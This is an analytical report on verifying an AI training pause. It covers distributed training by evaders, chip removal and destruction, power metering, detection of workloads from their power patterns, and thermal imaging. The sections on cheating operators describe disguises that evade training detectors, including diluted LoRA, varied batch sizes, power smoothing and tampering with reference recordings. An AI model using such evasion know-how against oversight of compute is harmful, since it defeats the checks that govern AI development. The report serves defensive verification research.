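An operator that already has chips elsewhere can resume the run without moving any. It can copy the checkpoint to another data center before the power goes off, and inspecting the site that lost power can't prove that no such copy exists. If every large cluster is under observation, the operator's remaining option is to spread the work over many small, undeclared clusters.

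Training a model across separate sites used to be impractical because the chips needed very fast links between them. Newer methods give each site its own copy of the model and a share of the data. Each site trains alone for a number of steps, then sends a compressed summary of its changes to the model. Software averages the summaries from all sites, and the cycle repeats. Rahman calculates that links of 100 megabits per second, slower than the average American home connection, can be enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that such methods could, within a decade, make large training runs hard to detect physically.

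Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate how much training an evader could do. Each site has at most the computing power of 16 H100s, which keeps it below the draft treaty's registration limit, and the run can last up to two years. The last column of the table shows how large an efficient run in a single data center would have to be to produce an equally good model.

| Size of the distributed run | Sites | Hardware cost | Equally good centralized run |
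|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵, a threshold in the EU's AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵, the size of Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶, the threshold in California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The advantage of hidden sites shrinks quickly with scale. The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and a small site has too little memory for a large model, so the evader has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. In the largest case, an evader with $3.8 billion of hardware gets a result that a single data center could match with about a fifth of the computation. That smaller amount is roughly what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, although an evader using current methods would get a better model than GPT-4 from it.

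The figures for the largest runs are also the least certain. The biggest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, which is less than half the draft treaty's limit. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of models with up to 16 billion weights, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. The conclusion that two small sites could exceed 10²⁴ operations requires much less extrapolation than the conclusion about thousands of sites.

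Rahman simulates training from scratch, but an operator whose data center has just lost power may already have a nearly finished model. The checkpoint of a 405-billion-weight model would be too big for the memory of 16 H100s, so several sites would have to share each copy, which would reduce efficiency further. However, Rahman considers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which usually come last, easier to distribute than the initial training. A hidden network might therefore be more useful for finishing a model than for starting one.

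Training across the two small sites would still be slow. A run that takes seven hours on 100,000 H100s could take them up to two years, which gives investigators far longer to find the sites. But stopping a large network would be harder than cutting the power to one building, which Kryś, Sharma and Egan describe as an erosion of "shutdownability". Some recent methods let a run continue after it loses several sites, so Rahman recommends that inspectors coordinate their visits across the whole suspected network.

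### How MIRI proposes to catch a hidden network

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the draft treaty already prohibited distributed training, but the rule was hard to enforce. If inspectors found one small cluster, its owner could deny that it belonged to anything larger. MIRI therefore added a rule that any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, must be registered, even if its chips are slow.

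The MIRI post estimates that this limit forces an evader to use five times as many sites and nearly doubles the cost. Rahman's full paper, published a month later, gives the same estimate for sites but puts the extra cost at roughly 50% for a model trained with 10²⁵ operations. The limit doesn't affect the cheapest case in the table, because each of the two sites there has exactly 16 H100s, which the limit allows. It has more effect on somewhat larger networks, which in Rahman's model rely on chips with extra memory.

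Finding the chips and the people involved is therefore at least as important. Rahman rates six possible countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
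| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four. Whistleblower programs work better as a network grows, because every site needs technicians to install and maintain the equipment, and any of them could report it. The MIRI post concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret. Rahman is more cautious and acknowledges that no single tool defeats a determined state.

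The caution seems warranted, because the largest network in the simulation needs about 75,000 chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million have no publicly identifiable owner. Intelligence agencies may know where many of those are. But until a registry covers most of them, a verifier can't rule out that a stopped run is continuing somewhere else.

### Removing, storing or destroying the chips

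If unplugging the chips seems too easy to undo, an operator can take them out of their racks, put them in sealed storage or destroy them. Each step makes a restart slower and takes longer to carry out. The times below are rough estimates for 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers, assuming that 50 pairs of technicians work around the clock and each pair needs half an hour per server.

| Measure | Time to carry out | Time to undo | What the verifier must keep watching |
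|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting and locking the power | Minutes to hours | About a day, possibly longer | Every power source |
| Removing the servers from the racks | About 5 days | A week or more | The servers and the empty racks |
| Moving them to sealed storage elsewhere | Weeks | Weeks | Seals, doors and chip counts |
| Destroying the chips | Weeks, including certification | Impossible without new chips | New chip deliveries |

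Once the chips are removed, inspectors can see at a glance that they are off. Sealed storage also separates the chips from the power and cooling they need. A warehouse with a supply of only 100 kilowatts can't run more than about 80 H100s, even if the seals are broken. Inspectors can also count the stored chips once and then check the seals. But storage puts a valuable stock of chips in one place, where thieves or a government that decides to leave the agreement could take them.

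Destroying the chips is the most certain option, provided that inspectors see it happen. The draft treaty prohibits governments from destroying AI chips without supervision, and it counts broken chips as working ones until the inspectorate certifies their destruction. Otherwise an operator could report working chips as scrap and send them to a hidden site. Destruction on this scale has precedents, such as the scrapping of dozens of warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

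However, shredding the chips at this one site would destroy hardware worth $2.5 billion, at the $25,000 per H100 that Rahman assumes, and their owner would also lose any lawful use of them. Barnett and colleagues list reversibility among the requirements for a halt, so that development can continue once it is safe. A government that isn't sure how long a halt should last will agree to a power cut far more readily than to destroying the chips.

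The measures also work well in sequence. An operator can cut the power on the first day, while inspectors install cameras and count the chips. If the halt lasts for weeks, technicians can empty the racks, starting with the largest sites, where a secret restart would produce results soonest. If the halt continues, the chips can go into sealed storage, and governments can put off deciding whether to destroy them until they know whether they will want them back.

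## What can power readings show about whether chips are idle?

An electricity meter can provide strong evidence that a group of AI chips has no power, but much weaker evidence that powered chips are idle, because an idle AI server still draws almost a quarter of the power it draws in training. A verifier has to judge whether the measured load is what the building's equipment would draw when idle, and a small hidden training run would barely change that load.

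### Unpowered, idle and working chips

An unpowered chip draws no power. An idle chip draws some because it is on and waiting for a job, and the processors, memory and fans around it keep running. A working chip draws several times as much as an idle one, and the amount depends on the job.

In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) tested a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The server drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle and typically 7.92 kilowatts while training a language model to answer questions about images. A stress test that pushed the chips and processors as hard as possible reached 8.43 kilowatts, well below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2.

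Most of the idle power goes to the parts around the chips. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) gives an average of 72.5 watts for an idle H100 in the Kestrel supercomputer, compared with about 696 watts under stress. Eight such chips would account for less than a third of the idle power at Brookhaven.

Nvidia now sells its newest chips in whole racks. According to *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026), a rack of 72 GB200 chips has a design power of 120 kilowatts, its successor has a design power of 135 kilowatts, and the next generation may need about 220. These figures are planning limits, so racks usually draw less power.

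*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a 150-megawatt Meta data center with about 83,000 GB200s. Meta splits each group of 72 chips between two racks and budgets 49.2 kilowatts for each rack. When its engineers trained a test model with each chip limited to 1,020 watts, a rack's corrected readings came close to that budget. The table's idle figure for this rack is an estimate that assumes the rack idles at the same share of its training power as the H100 server.

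| State | Server with 8 H100s | Meta's rack with 36 GB200s |
|---|---|---|
| Unpowered | 0 | 0 |
| Idle | 1.86 kW | About 12 kW (estimate) |
| Training a language model | 7.92 kW | About 49 kW |
| Rated maximum | 10.2 kW | 72 kW (sum of the parts) |

Power is a poor guide to how much work a chip is doing. On the Brookhaven server, training an image-recognition model drew 4.68 kilowatts when each step processed 512 images and 6.26 kilowatts when each step processed 4,096. The lower-power run used four times as much energy because it lasted more than 26 hours, while the other lasted about five.

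### Why "unpowered" is easier to verify than "idle"

If an operator claims that its chips are unpowered, the power reading should be zero regardless of the type of chip or the weather, and an electrician can confirm this at any rack with a voltage tester. If the operator claims that the chips are idle, the verifier needs to know how much power thousands of idle machines should draw, which varies with temperature, fan speed and settings.

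Suppose the operator of a site with 100,000 H100s claims that it is idle. Its 12,500 servers would draw about 23 megawatts before cooling, or roughly 50,000 megawatt-hours over 90 days. A secret training run of 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit, would add only about 525 megawatt-hours, or about 1%, because the servers it uses already draw their idle power. Hot weather could easily hide such a change, since Ardestani and colleagues found that cooling power at the Meta site rose in summer and sometimes exceeded the planned amount.

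If the same site claimed to be unpowered, it might draw 0.5 megawatts for lighting, security and pumps. The same run over the same 90 days would then raise its consumption by almost two-thirds, an increase any careful verifier would notice.

Idle chips can also start work within seconds, while a cold restart takes about a day. That makes idling attractive to an operator, but it requires the verifier to watch continuously, because any gap in the readings could conceal some training.

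### Comparing the power with the declared equipment

Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call power accounting. A verifier works out how much power a data center should draw from the type and number of its chips, then compares this with the actual draw. They propose it as a way to find undeclared chips, but the same comparison can test a claim that declared chips are idle or off:

**unexplained power = measured power − expected power of the declared equipment**

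They note that the method is difficult when a data center combines older and newer chips. Newer chips do more work with the same power, and Scher and Thiergart put the improvement at about 1.6 times a year. In planning figures from Meta, Ardestani and colleagues estimate that 150 megawatts can support 108,000 H100s or 86,000 GB200s, and that the GB200s would do 1.9 times as much work in total. A verifier who knows only that the site draws 150 megawatts could therefore be wrong about its computing power by almost a factor of two. An operator could exploit this by declaring old chips and installing fewer, faster ones that draw the same total power.

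The other difficulty they name is a mix of AI and non-AI chips. Ordinary servers draw a lot of power even when idle. *Improving the Energy Efficiency of High Throughput Computing* (2026) reports measurements of two servers that idled at 54% and 66% of their maximum power. In a mixed-use facility, such machines add a large load that varies with demand and could mask the power use of a group of AI chips.

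Nobody can predict power use exactly, even for a single type of chip. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez et al., 2025) presents a model that predicts the power of an H100 server from the number of operations it performs in training. The model's average error was 11.4%, compared with 27–37% for estimates based on the manufacturer's rating. At a site training on 100,000 H100s, an 11.4% error would be about 11 megawatts, enough to run more than 11,000 undeclared chips.

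Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest estimating a data center's total computation from its energy use. They warn that such coarse measurements may detect only large violations, and the errors Newkirk and colleagues found support this. Power accounting works much better after a shutdown, when the expected power is close to zero, so an 11% error in predicting it hardly matters.

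### How many chips could a dark AI site hide?

The calculation is simplest for a site that hosts only AI. Take the site with 100,000 H100s again, at 1.3 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server. If the site still draws 0.5 megawatts after the shutdown, and the verifier can't explain any of it, the most it could hide is:

**500 kW ÷ 1.3 kW per chip ≈ 385 chips**

That is less than 0.4% of the chips on the site. They would take about 75 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, but only seven or eight days to reach the stricter limit of 10²³ for existing models.

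The estimate of 385 chips is probably too low, because 1.3 kilowatts per chip is close to the manufacturer's rating. At the training power that Latif and colleagues measured, about 0.99 kilowatts per chip, the same 500 kilowatts could run around 505 chips. An evader could run even more by setting each chip's power limit below normal. Ardestani and colleagues project that reducing a GB200 from 1,200 to 900 watts, a 25% cut, would lower its performance by only 12%.

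The verifier can explain most of the residual load by watching the meter while staff switch off the pumps, lights and office circuits one at a time. If these account for 400 of the 500 kilowatts, the remaining 100 kilowatts could run about 100 chips, which would need more than nine months to perform 10²⁴ operations. The verifier could then trace the remaining circuits by hand.

A few chips could still go unnoticed. Sixteen H100s, the number at which the draft treaty requires registration, draw about 21 kilowatts, or 4% of the 0.5-megawatt residual load. A large pump or a few air conditioners could change the reading by as much whenever they switch on, so a single meter for the whole site may not reveal the chips. Sixteen H100s alone would take four or five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so they matter mainly as part of a distributed run.

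### Who holds the readings

The operator has by far the most detailed readings. In Meta's data center, the power supplies in each rack record how much they draw, sensors in the distribution panels measure groups of racks, and others measure the larger switchboards. Ardestani and colleagues found that the rack sensors consistently overstated the power, so they corrected those readings using the panel sensors and an oscilloscope. A bigger problem for a verifier is that the operator's own software collects the data, and a dishonest operator could alter it or replay an old recording.

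The electric utility measures the supply at each grid connection for billing, typically every 15 minutes or every hour. The grid operator usually sees the flow through nearby substations every few seconds. Both are more independent than the data center's operator, so their records are valuable when a national regulator is checking a company. But a government that wanted to cheat on a treaty could order its utility to report false figures. Utility readings also don't include power generated on site.

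A foreign verifier would therefore want its own meter. Technicians can clamp current sensors around the existing cables, connect the meter to the voltage, and seal everything in a box that shows any tampering. The verifier needs a sealed meter on every grid connection, generator and battery system.

### Where to put the meter, and how accurate it must be

The closer a meter is to the chips, the fewer chips could run unnoticed within its margin of error. Good utility meters are typically accurate to within 0.2–0.5%, but at a very large site even that error is a lot of power. The table applies a 0.5% error to Meta's data center, where each GB200 and its share of the rack draw about 1.4 kilowatts. The data center has five buildings with four halls each, and each hall has three main switchboards.

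| Metering point | Capacity | Number needed | Power within a 0.5% error | GB200s this could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site | 150 MW | At least 1 | 750 kW | About 550 |
| Main switchboard | About 3 MW | 60 | 15 kW | 11 |
| Distribution panel | 197.5 kW | About 580 | 1 kW | None |
| Rack | 49.2 kW | About 2,300 | 0.25 kW | None |

Metering the main switchboards looks like a good compromise. With 60 meters, a verifier could cover the entire site and detect groups of about a dozen chips, at least when it knows how much power the rest of the equipment should draw. Metering the panels would be more precise but would require nearly ten times as many meters.

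A power cut can make a site's main power sensors less accurate. Engineers choose sensors to suit the full load, and accuracy standards typically don't cover readings below about 1% of that load. If a 130-megawatt site falls to 0.5 megawatts, its main sensors are reading 0.4% of their range. The verifier should therefore install a second, smaller meter for the circuits that stay on. The verifier can test this meter by switching on a 20-kilowatt heater, since a meter that doesn't register the heater would also miss 16 H100s.

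The verifier also has to decide how often the meter takes readings. A monthly total is enough to confirm that a site used almost no energy last month, but an alarm needs much more frequent readings. Since 100,000 H100s can perform 10²³ operations in 42 minutes, an hourly reading could arrive after the operator had broken the limit.

### Measuring the power from outside the fence

Some governments might refuse to let foreign inspectors install meters. Wasil and colleagues suggest that other states could then use grid data obtained through espionage or devices that measure activity on the grid, though they don't name a particular device.

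A sensor near a power line can estimate how much power is flowing by measuring the magnetic field that the current creates. The energy data company Genscape sold traders estimates of power plants' output based partly on such sensors. A similar sensor near a data center's overhead lines should be able to show that a flow of 100 megawatts has stopped.

Buried cables are harder to measure from outside a data center because the fields of their conductors largely cancel out a short distance away. An outside sensor also misses power generated on site, and Wasil and colleagues list placing a data center inside a power plant as a way to evade energy monitoring. Outside measurements are therefore most useful for checking an operator's figures and choosing which sites to inspect.

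### Recognizing training by its power pattern

If some chips stay on, the verifier may want to know what they are doing. Training and inference can draw similar amounts of power, so the verifier can't rely on the amount to tell them apart, but the pattern of power use over time may help. Researchers published several tests of this idea in 2026.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200, a close relative of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings with 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, one of which was an idle chip. They trained software to sort the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, and it was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief but noticeable drop in power when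 the chip updates the model's weights, which happens because the update depends mostly on moving data through memory.

A chip's built-in sensors can serve the same purpose. Rahman and Tajdari used them to identify training with 98.2% accuracy on nine types of chip (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). This method needs no new equipment, but the readings pass through software that the operator controls. An external probe bypasses that software but requires physical access to every chip the verifier wants to monitor.

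Both methods require examples of training for the software to learn from. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead taught the software to recognize only permitted activity, which was being idle, reading users' prompts and generating answers. The software flagged anything that looked different, including at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. When Kimpson hid 188 short bursts of training among inference, a continuous monitor caught all of them, with a typical delay of three seconds.

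This result is relevant to claims that chips are idle, because the monitor flagged only 0.1% of the windows in which the chip really was idle. However, the probes in both external tests respond only to changes in current and can't measure total power, so a verifier who wants to confirm that a chip is off still needs an ordinary meter or a voltage test.

### Finding training with one meter for the whole site

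Attaching a probe to each of 100,000 chips would be a huge job, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* whether a single meter at the site's supply could be enough to detect training. In a large training run, the chips exchange results about once a second, and the site's power draw dips each time. Inference doesn't have this steady rhythm because requests arrive at irregular times.

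The rhythm of a real training run's power use speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links get congested. Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a faint tone as its pitch changes. In their simulations, it detected at least 96% of the training runs that nobody tried to hide and raised a false alarm in 1% of the cases without a large run.

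The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Ordinary billing data is far too coarse. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) notes that training looks like a steady industrial load in hourly data.

The main reason for caution is that Kimpson and colleagues had to simulate the power data with a mathematical model, because facility-scale measurements are proprietary, and they designed the inference part themselves. Some honest activities could also set off the detector. If a site processes a large batch of requests in regular cycles, for example, its power may rise and fall much as it does in training.

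### What changes when the operator is trying to cheat

An accuracy of 97% or 98% is an average over the examples that researchers collected. A state that wants to break a treaty can obtain the detection software, test disguises on its own chips, and use only the one that works best, so a method's worst result matters much more than its average.

| Test | Where the power was measured | Training without a disguise | Hardest case tested |
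|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Sensors built into the chips | 98.2% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Probe on one H200 | At least 99.9% of windows flagged | 0%, after tampering with the reference recordings |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site meter | At least 96% of runs detected | 27% of five-minute windows, 87% of runs within a day |

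Rahman and Tajdari, like Gargiulo and Kulp, found that the hardest disguise to detect was a diluted form of low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so the updates that reveal training are short, and in the diluted form the operator surrounds them with ordinary inference. Gargiulo and Kulp improved their results with a rule that checks for the dip in power during an update. They also found that their software handled new disguises less well than new models, which is worrying because a verifier can't know what disguise a state will invent.

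Kimpson's method depends less on anticipating disguises, but an operator can attack it by secretly training while the verifier records the permitted work. The software scores each window by how unusual it looks and sets the alarm level so that only the most unusual 5% of the recorded windows would exceed it. If training takes up slightly more than 5% of the recording, it pushes the alarm level up. In Kimpson's test, adding 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to 340 windows of permitted work (about half an hour) was enough to make the software miss an entire hidden run.

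Running some obvious training to check that the alarm goes off would not have exposed the tampering in the test, because the software still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training. A better defense is to have inspectors control the chips while they make the recordings. Kimpson also didn't test an operator who adjusts the disguise to the detector, which a well-funded state would probably do.

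For whole-site readings, the best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found was to randomly vary the amount of data in each training step, which breaks up the rhythm. It hid 73% of the five-minute windows, but a day of observation was still enough to detect 87% of the runs. The disguise also makes training less efficient. In small experiments, an equally good model took 93% more computation. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises slowed training by 28–69%. A detector that a state can evade may still be worthwhile if evasion nearly doubles the computation a run needs.

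But smoothing the power may slow the work much less. Ardestani and colleagues describe a Meta program that protects the grid from sudden power swings by giving the chips meaningless calculations whenever they would otherwise pause. They report that it removes the swings from training and slows the work by less than 3%. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a similar tactic and still detected every run, so smoothing may leave a faint rhythm that Meta's slower sensors didn't pick up. Only fast measurements at a real site could resolve this. Large batteries could also flatten the load, in which case the verifier would need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

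False alarms are another obstacle to monitoring chips on the scale of a treaty. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. One alarm is too little data for a reliable rate, but if that rate were typical, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 alarms an hour. Scher and Thiergart also write that just manufacturing enough sensors for the world's AI chips could take many months or a couple of years.

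These disguises make training look like other work. They would not help an operator who claims the chips have no power, because a disguised training run still draws about as much electricity as an ordinary one.

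## What can thermal imaging add?

Almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and the heat has to leave the building. A site that draws 100 megawatts therefore gives off about 100 megawatts of heat, whether the power comes from the grid, a battery or a diesel generator. Thermal imaging thus complements the utility's meter, which doesn't measure power generated on site. When data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup power in July 2024, a thermal camera over those sites would have shown warm cooling equipment and hot generator exhausts.

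On-site generation also adds heat. A gas turbine turns roughly 35–40% of its fuel's energy into electricity, so a plant that supplies 100 megawatts of electricity releases 150–185 megawatts of heat, mostly through its exhaust stacks.

Thermal images have already shown machines running when officials had heard that they were not, but they are much weaker evidence that a whole site is off.

### What an infrared camera measures

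All surfaces give off infrared radiation, and warmer ones give off more:

**radiated power per square meter = ε × σ × T⁴**

A surface emits εσT⁴ watts of radiation per square meter, where T is its temperature in kelvins, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and ε, the emissivity, is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the material. A concrete roof at 27°C emits roughly 440 watts per square meter, and each extra degree adds about 6. The camera measures this radiation, and software converts it into a temperature.

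The camera can't measure how much heat is leaving the building. Satellites record the radiative temperature of the surfaces in view, according to *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025), and that can differ a lot from the air temperature. Most of a data center's heat leaves in moving air, which is nearly transparent to these cameras. They instead detect the equipment the heat passes through, such as cooling coils, fans and exhaust stacks. Bare metal can look colder than it is because it has a low emissivity and reflects the cold sky.

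It is therefore safer to compare a cooling unit with its neighbors, or with an earlier image of the same unit, than to trust its absolute temperature. *HeatMat* (2026), which simulates heat in cities, matched the pattern of a satellite image of Detroit but not its absolute temperatures. The paper suggests the temperatures differed partly because the satellite data was not corrected for emissivity or the atmosphere.

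### What each camera could see at a 100-megawatt site

Suppose the buildings and cooling yards of a 100-megawatt site cover 10 hectares. The costs in the table are rough estimates.

| Instrument | Smallest detail | How often | Cost | What it could show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat (public satellites) | 100 m | Every 16 days | Free | The site as about 10 pixels |
| HotSat-2 (commercial satellite) | 3.5 m | Daily | Hundreds to thousands of dollars per image | Rows of cooling units, perhaps single large ones |
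| Aircraft | Under 1 m | On request | Thousands of dollars per flight | Every cooling unit and generator |
| Drone | A few centimeters | Several times a day | $5,000–15,000 to buy | Single fans and exhaust pipes |
| Fixed or hand-held camera | Millimeters to centimeters | Continuously, if fixed | $500–10,000 each | Single servers, cables and pipes |

The Landsat figures come from *HeatMat*. The London company SatVu operates HotSat-2, and the daily schedule comes from *SatVu* by UP42, which sells the company's images. The catalog starts in 2026 and includes a sample image of a data center in Abilene, Texas.

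Resolution matters because each pixel shows the average temperature of the area it covers. If the site's cooling units cover 2,000 square meters and are 15°C warmer than their surroundings, they raise the average across 10 hectares by only 0.3°C, which Landsat might not detect. HotSat-2 would show most of the 15°C difference in about 160 pixels.

Both satellites could miss a training run that falls between images. A 100-megawatt site could hold about 77,000 H100s, enough to complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations in around nine hours. More than 40 such runs would fit between two Landsat passes, and two between daily images. Orbits are also predictable, so an operator could pause the chips before each pass and let the cooling equipment return to air temperature.

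The great advantage of satellites is that a foreign verifier can use them without the host government's permission. Flying a drone over a data center requires that permission, and placing cameras beside the racks requires even more cooperation.

### Turbines that were supposed to be off

The clearest evidence for thermal imaging comes from Memphis, where xAI powered its Colossus data center with gas turbines. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, arranged a flight over the site and photographed 35 turbines, nearly double the number previously known. The city's mayor then said xAI had told him it was operating only 15. Days later a second flight carried a thermal camera. The center's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off significant heat. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center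 Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025) reports that xAI had applied for permits for 15 turbines.

The images settled a factual question within days, at little cost and without the company's help, but they had less effect on the regulators. County officials maintained that the turbines needed no permit, and in July they issued permits for 15 of them.

Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom, repeated the exercise with a drone in January 2026 at the gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that supplies Colossus 2. According to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, several experts who analyzed the thermal images concluded that 15 of 27 unpermitted turbines were running. Nearly two weeks earlier, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had reiterated that such turbines need permits. xAI didn't respond to requests for comment. The state regulator didn't dispute that turbines were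 operating, but said they counted as portable units and were temporarily exempt under state law. The EPA referred questions about permits to local authorities.

Public records that Floodlight obtained show that xAI had used 18 of the 27 turbines since at least November, so at least three working turbines were off when the drone flew over. According to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*, the whole array could generate nearly 500 megawatts. That is about 18 megawatts per turbine, so three turbines could run roughly 40,000 H100s. A cold turbine may still be ready to start, so a verifier has to lock it as well as photograph it.

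Satellites can also check on gas plants by detecting their pollution. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) describes how NASA's TEMPO instrument did this for the Southaven plant. TEMPO covers the contiguous United States every hour, far more often than the thermal satellites, but it needs daylight and each pixel measures 2 by 4.5 kilometers. It could show that a large plant is burning gas, but not which turbines are on. The Southaven plant is about 1.5 kilometers from the data center, so a thermal image of the data center alone would have missed it.

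### Evidence from orbit about data centers themselves

Scher and Thiergart list infrared satellites as a way to detect data centers in use and rate the method highly feasible within a year. They reason that a data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run continuously, while an empty building would warm up in the sun and cool at night. Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers, since the heat of so many chips is hard to mask. Both arguments are based on physics, and neither report includes a trial at a real data center.

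In December 2025, SatVu (2025) published a thermal image at 3.5-meter resolution of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas. The company says that heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards clearly shows which parts of the site are active. That is plausible and close to what a verifier would want to know. But SatVu sells these images, and its announcement included no meter readings from the site to confirm which parts were running.

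The announcement also described the activity as "near-real-time", although the image was at least about two years old. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* traces the image to HotSat-1, whose camera later failed. HotSat-1 worked only from June to December 2023, according to eoPortal's *Satellite Vu*. A verification system that relied on one commercial satellite could lose its thermal images just as suddenly.

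The largest study of data centers' temperatures from orbit, *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues, 2026), is harder to interpret. It combined NASA temperature maps from 2004 to 2024 with the locations of 8,472 data centers outside dense urban areas. For each site, it compared the land surface temperature in the month the data center opened with the average over the previous five years. The average rise was about 2°C, with a range of 0.3°C to 9.1°C, and the study reports a 1°C rise as far as 4.5 kilometers away.

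Waste heat seems unlikely to have caused this warming. If it had, even coarse satellite maps could help to show whether a data center was running. Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, points out that most of the sites were small, at around 10–20 megawatts, and that operators power them up gradually. He argues that concrete roofs and car parks, which absorb sunlight, are enough to explain the rise. The blogger Andy Masley likewise attributes it to the surface of the buildings, which would warm in the same way without servers inside.

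A rough calculation supports the critics. Spreading 15 megawatts over a circle with a radius of 4.5 kilometers gives about 0.24 watts per square meter. Keeping the ground 1°C warmer takes more than 5 watts per square meter, over 20 times as much, just to replace the extra heat it radiates. But the critics' explanation doesn't account for the timing, because builders usually finish the roof and car park months before a data center opens, and the study shows the jump at the opening date. Even so, heat from the chips is unlikely to have caused the jump. If roofs and car parks caused it, the warming would continue after a power cut.

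### What can fool a thermal camera

Clouds are the most common obstacle for a satellite. *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature* (2026) explains that water droplets and ice absorb infrared radiation from the ground and emit their own at a lower temperature, so the satellite measures the top of the cloud. Thin cloud is more misleading because it lowers the reading only slightly, which could make a running site look cooler than it is. No infrared camera can see through thick cloud, although SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises monitoring that works "regardless of weather". Aircraft and drones can fly below the clouds.

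Sunlight can make a dark roof 20–30°C warmer than the air, which easily hides the warmth of a few cooling units. The best time to take a thermal image is just before dawn, when surfaces have had all night to lose the day's heat.

Many data centers cool themselves by evaporating water, and a cooling tower may be only slightly warmer than its surroundings while it removes tens of megawatts of heat. The verifier can also check the operator's claim with a meter on the water supply, since removing 100 megawatts entirely by evaporation would take about 3.6 million liters of water a day. A water meter doesn't help at sites that recirculate their water in sealed loops.

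An operator can also hide heat by moving it. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. A small lake would warm noticeably, and SatVu's *High resolution thermal data from space* lists warm water among the things the company's images can reveal. But 100 megawatts released into a river flowing at 100 cubic meters per second would warm it by only about 0.24°C once mixed. Some data centers have legitimate reasons to pipe heat to nearby homes, and those pipes would need their own sensors. An agreement on verified power cuts could require the operator to disclose every route by which heat leaves the site and forbid covering the cooling equipment. Wasil and colleagues similarly suggest that START-like commitments could prevent interference with remote sensing.

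Some equipment can be warm when no chip is running. Large buildings can take days to cool after a power cut, and a turbine casing can stay warm for hours. Standby diesel generators often have heaters that keep the engine warm so that it starts quickly, so a hot exhaust pipe is better evidence than a warm engine that the generator is running. A transformer gives off some heat whenever it is connected to a live supply, even with no load, so a warm transformer long after the supposed cut suggests that someone has left it connected.

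Infrared images also can't distinguish AI from other computing. The machines in Rockdale were mining bitcoin, but AI chips that used the same cooling equipment could produce much the same image. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that ordinary satellite photographs are also unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others, and that AI data centers may even be mistaken for other industrial buildings. In a mixed-use facility, the non-AI servers would keep some cooling units warm after a partial shutdown.

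### Showing that a site is off

None of the images from Memphis, Southaven or Rockdale shows a data center whose operator had cut all the power, so they don't test that claim. A test would be fairly simple. When an operator shuts down a site for maintenance, researchers could photograph it before and after while a meter records the load, then switch on a few servers without telling the people who analyze the images. The results would show how quickly the equipment cools and how small a load the camera can detect.

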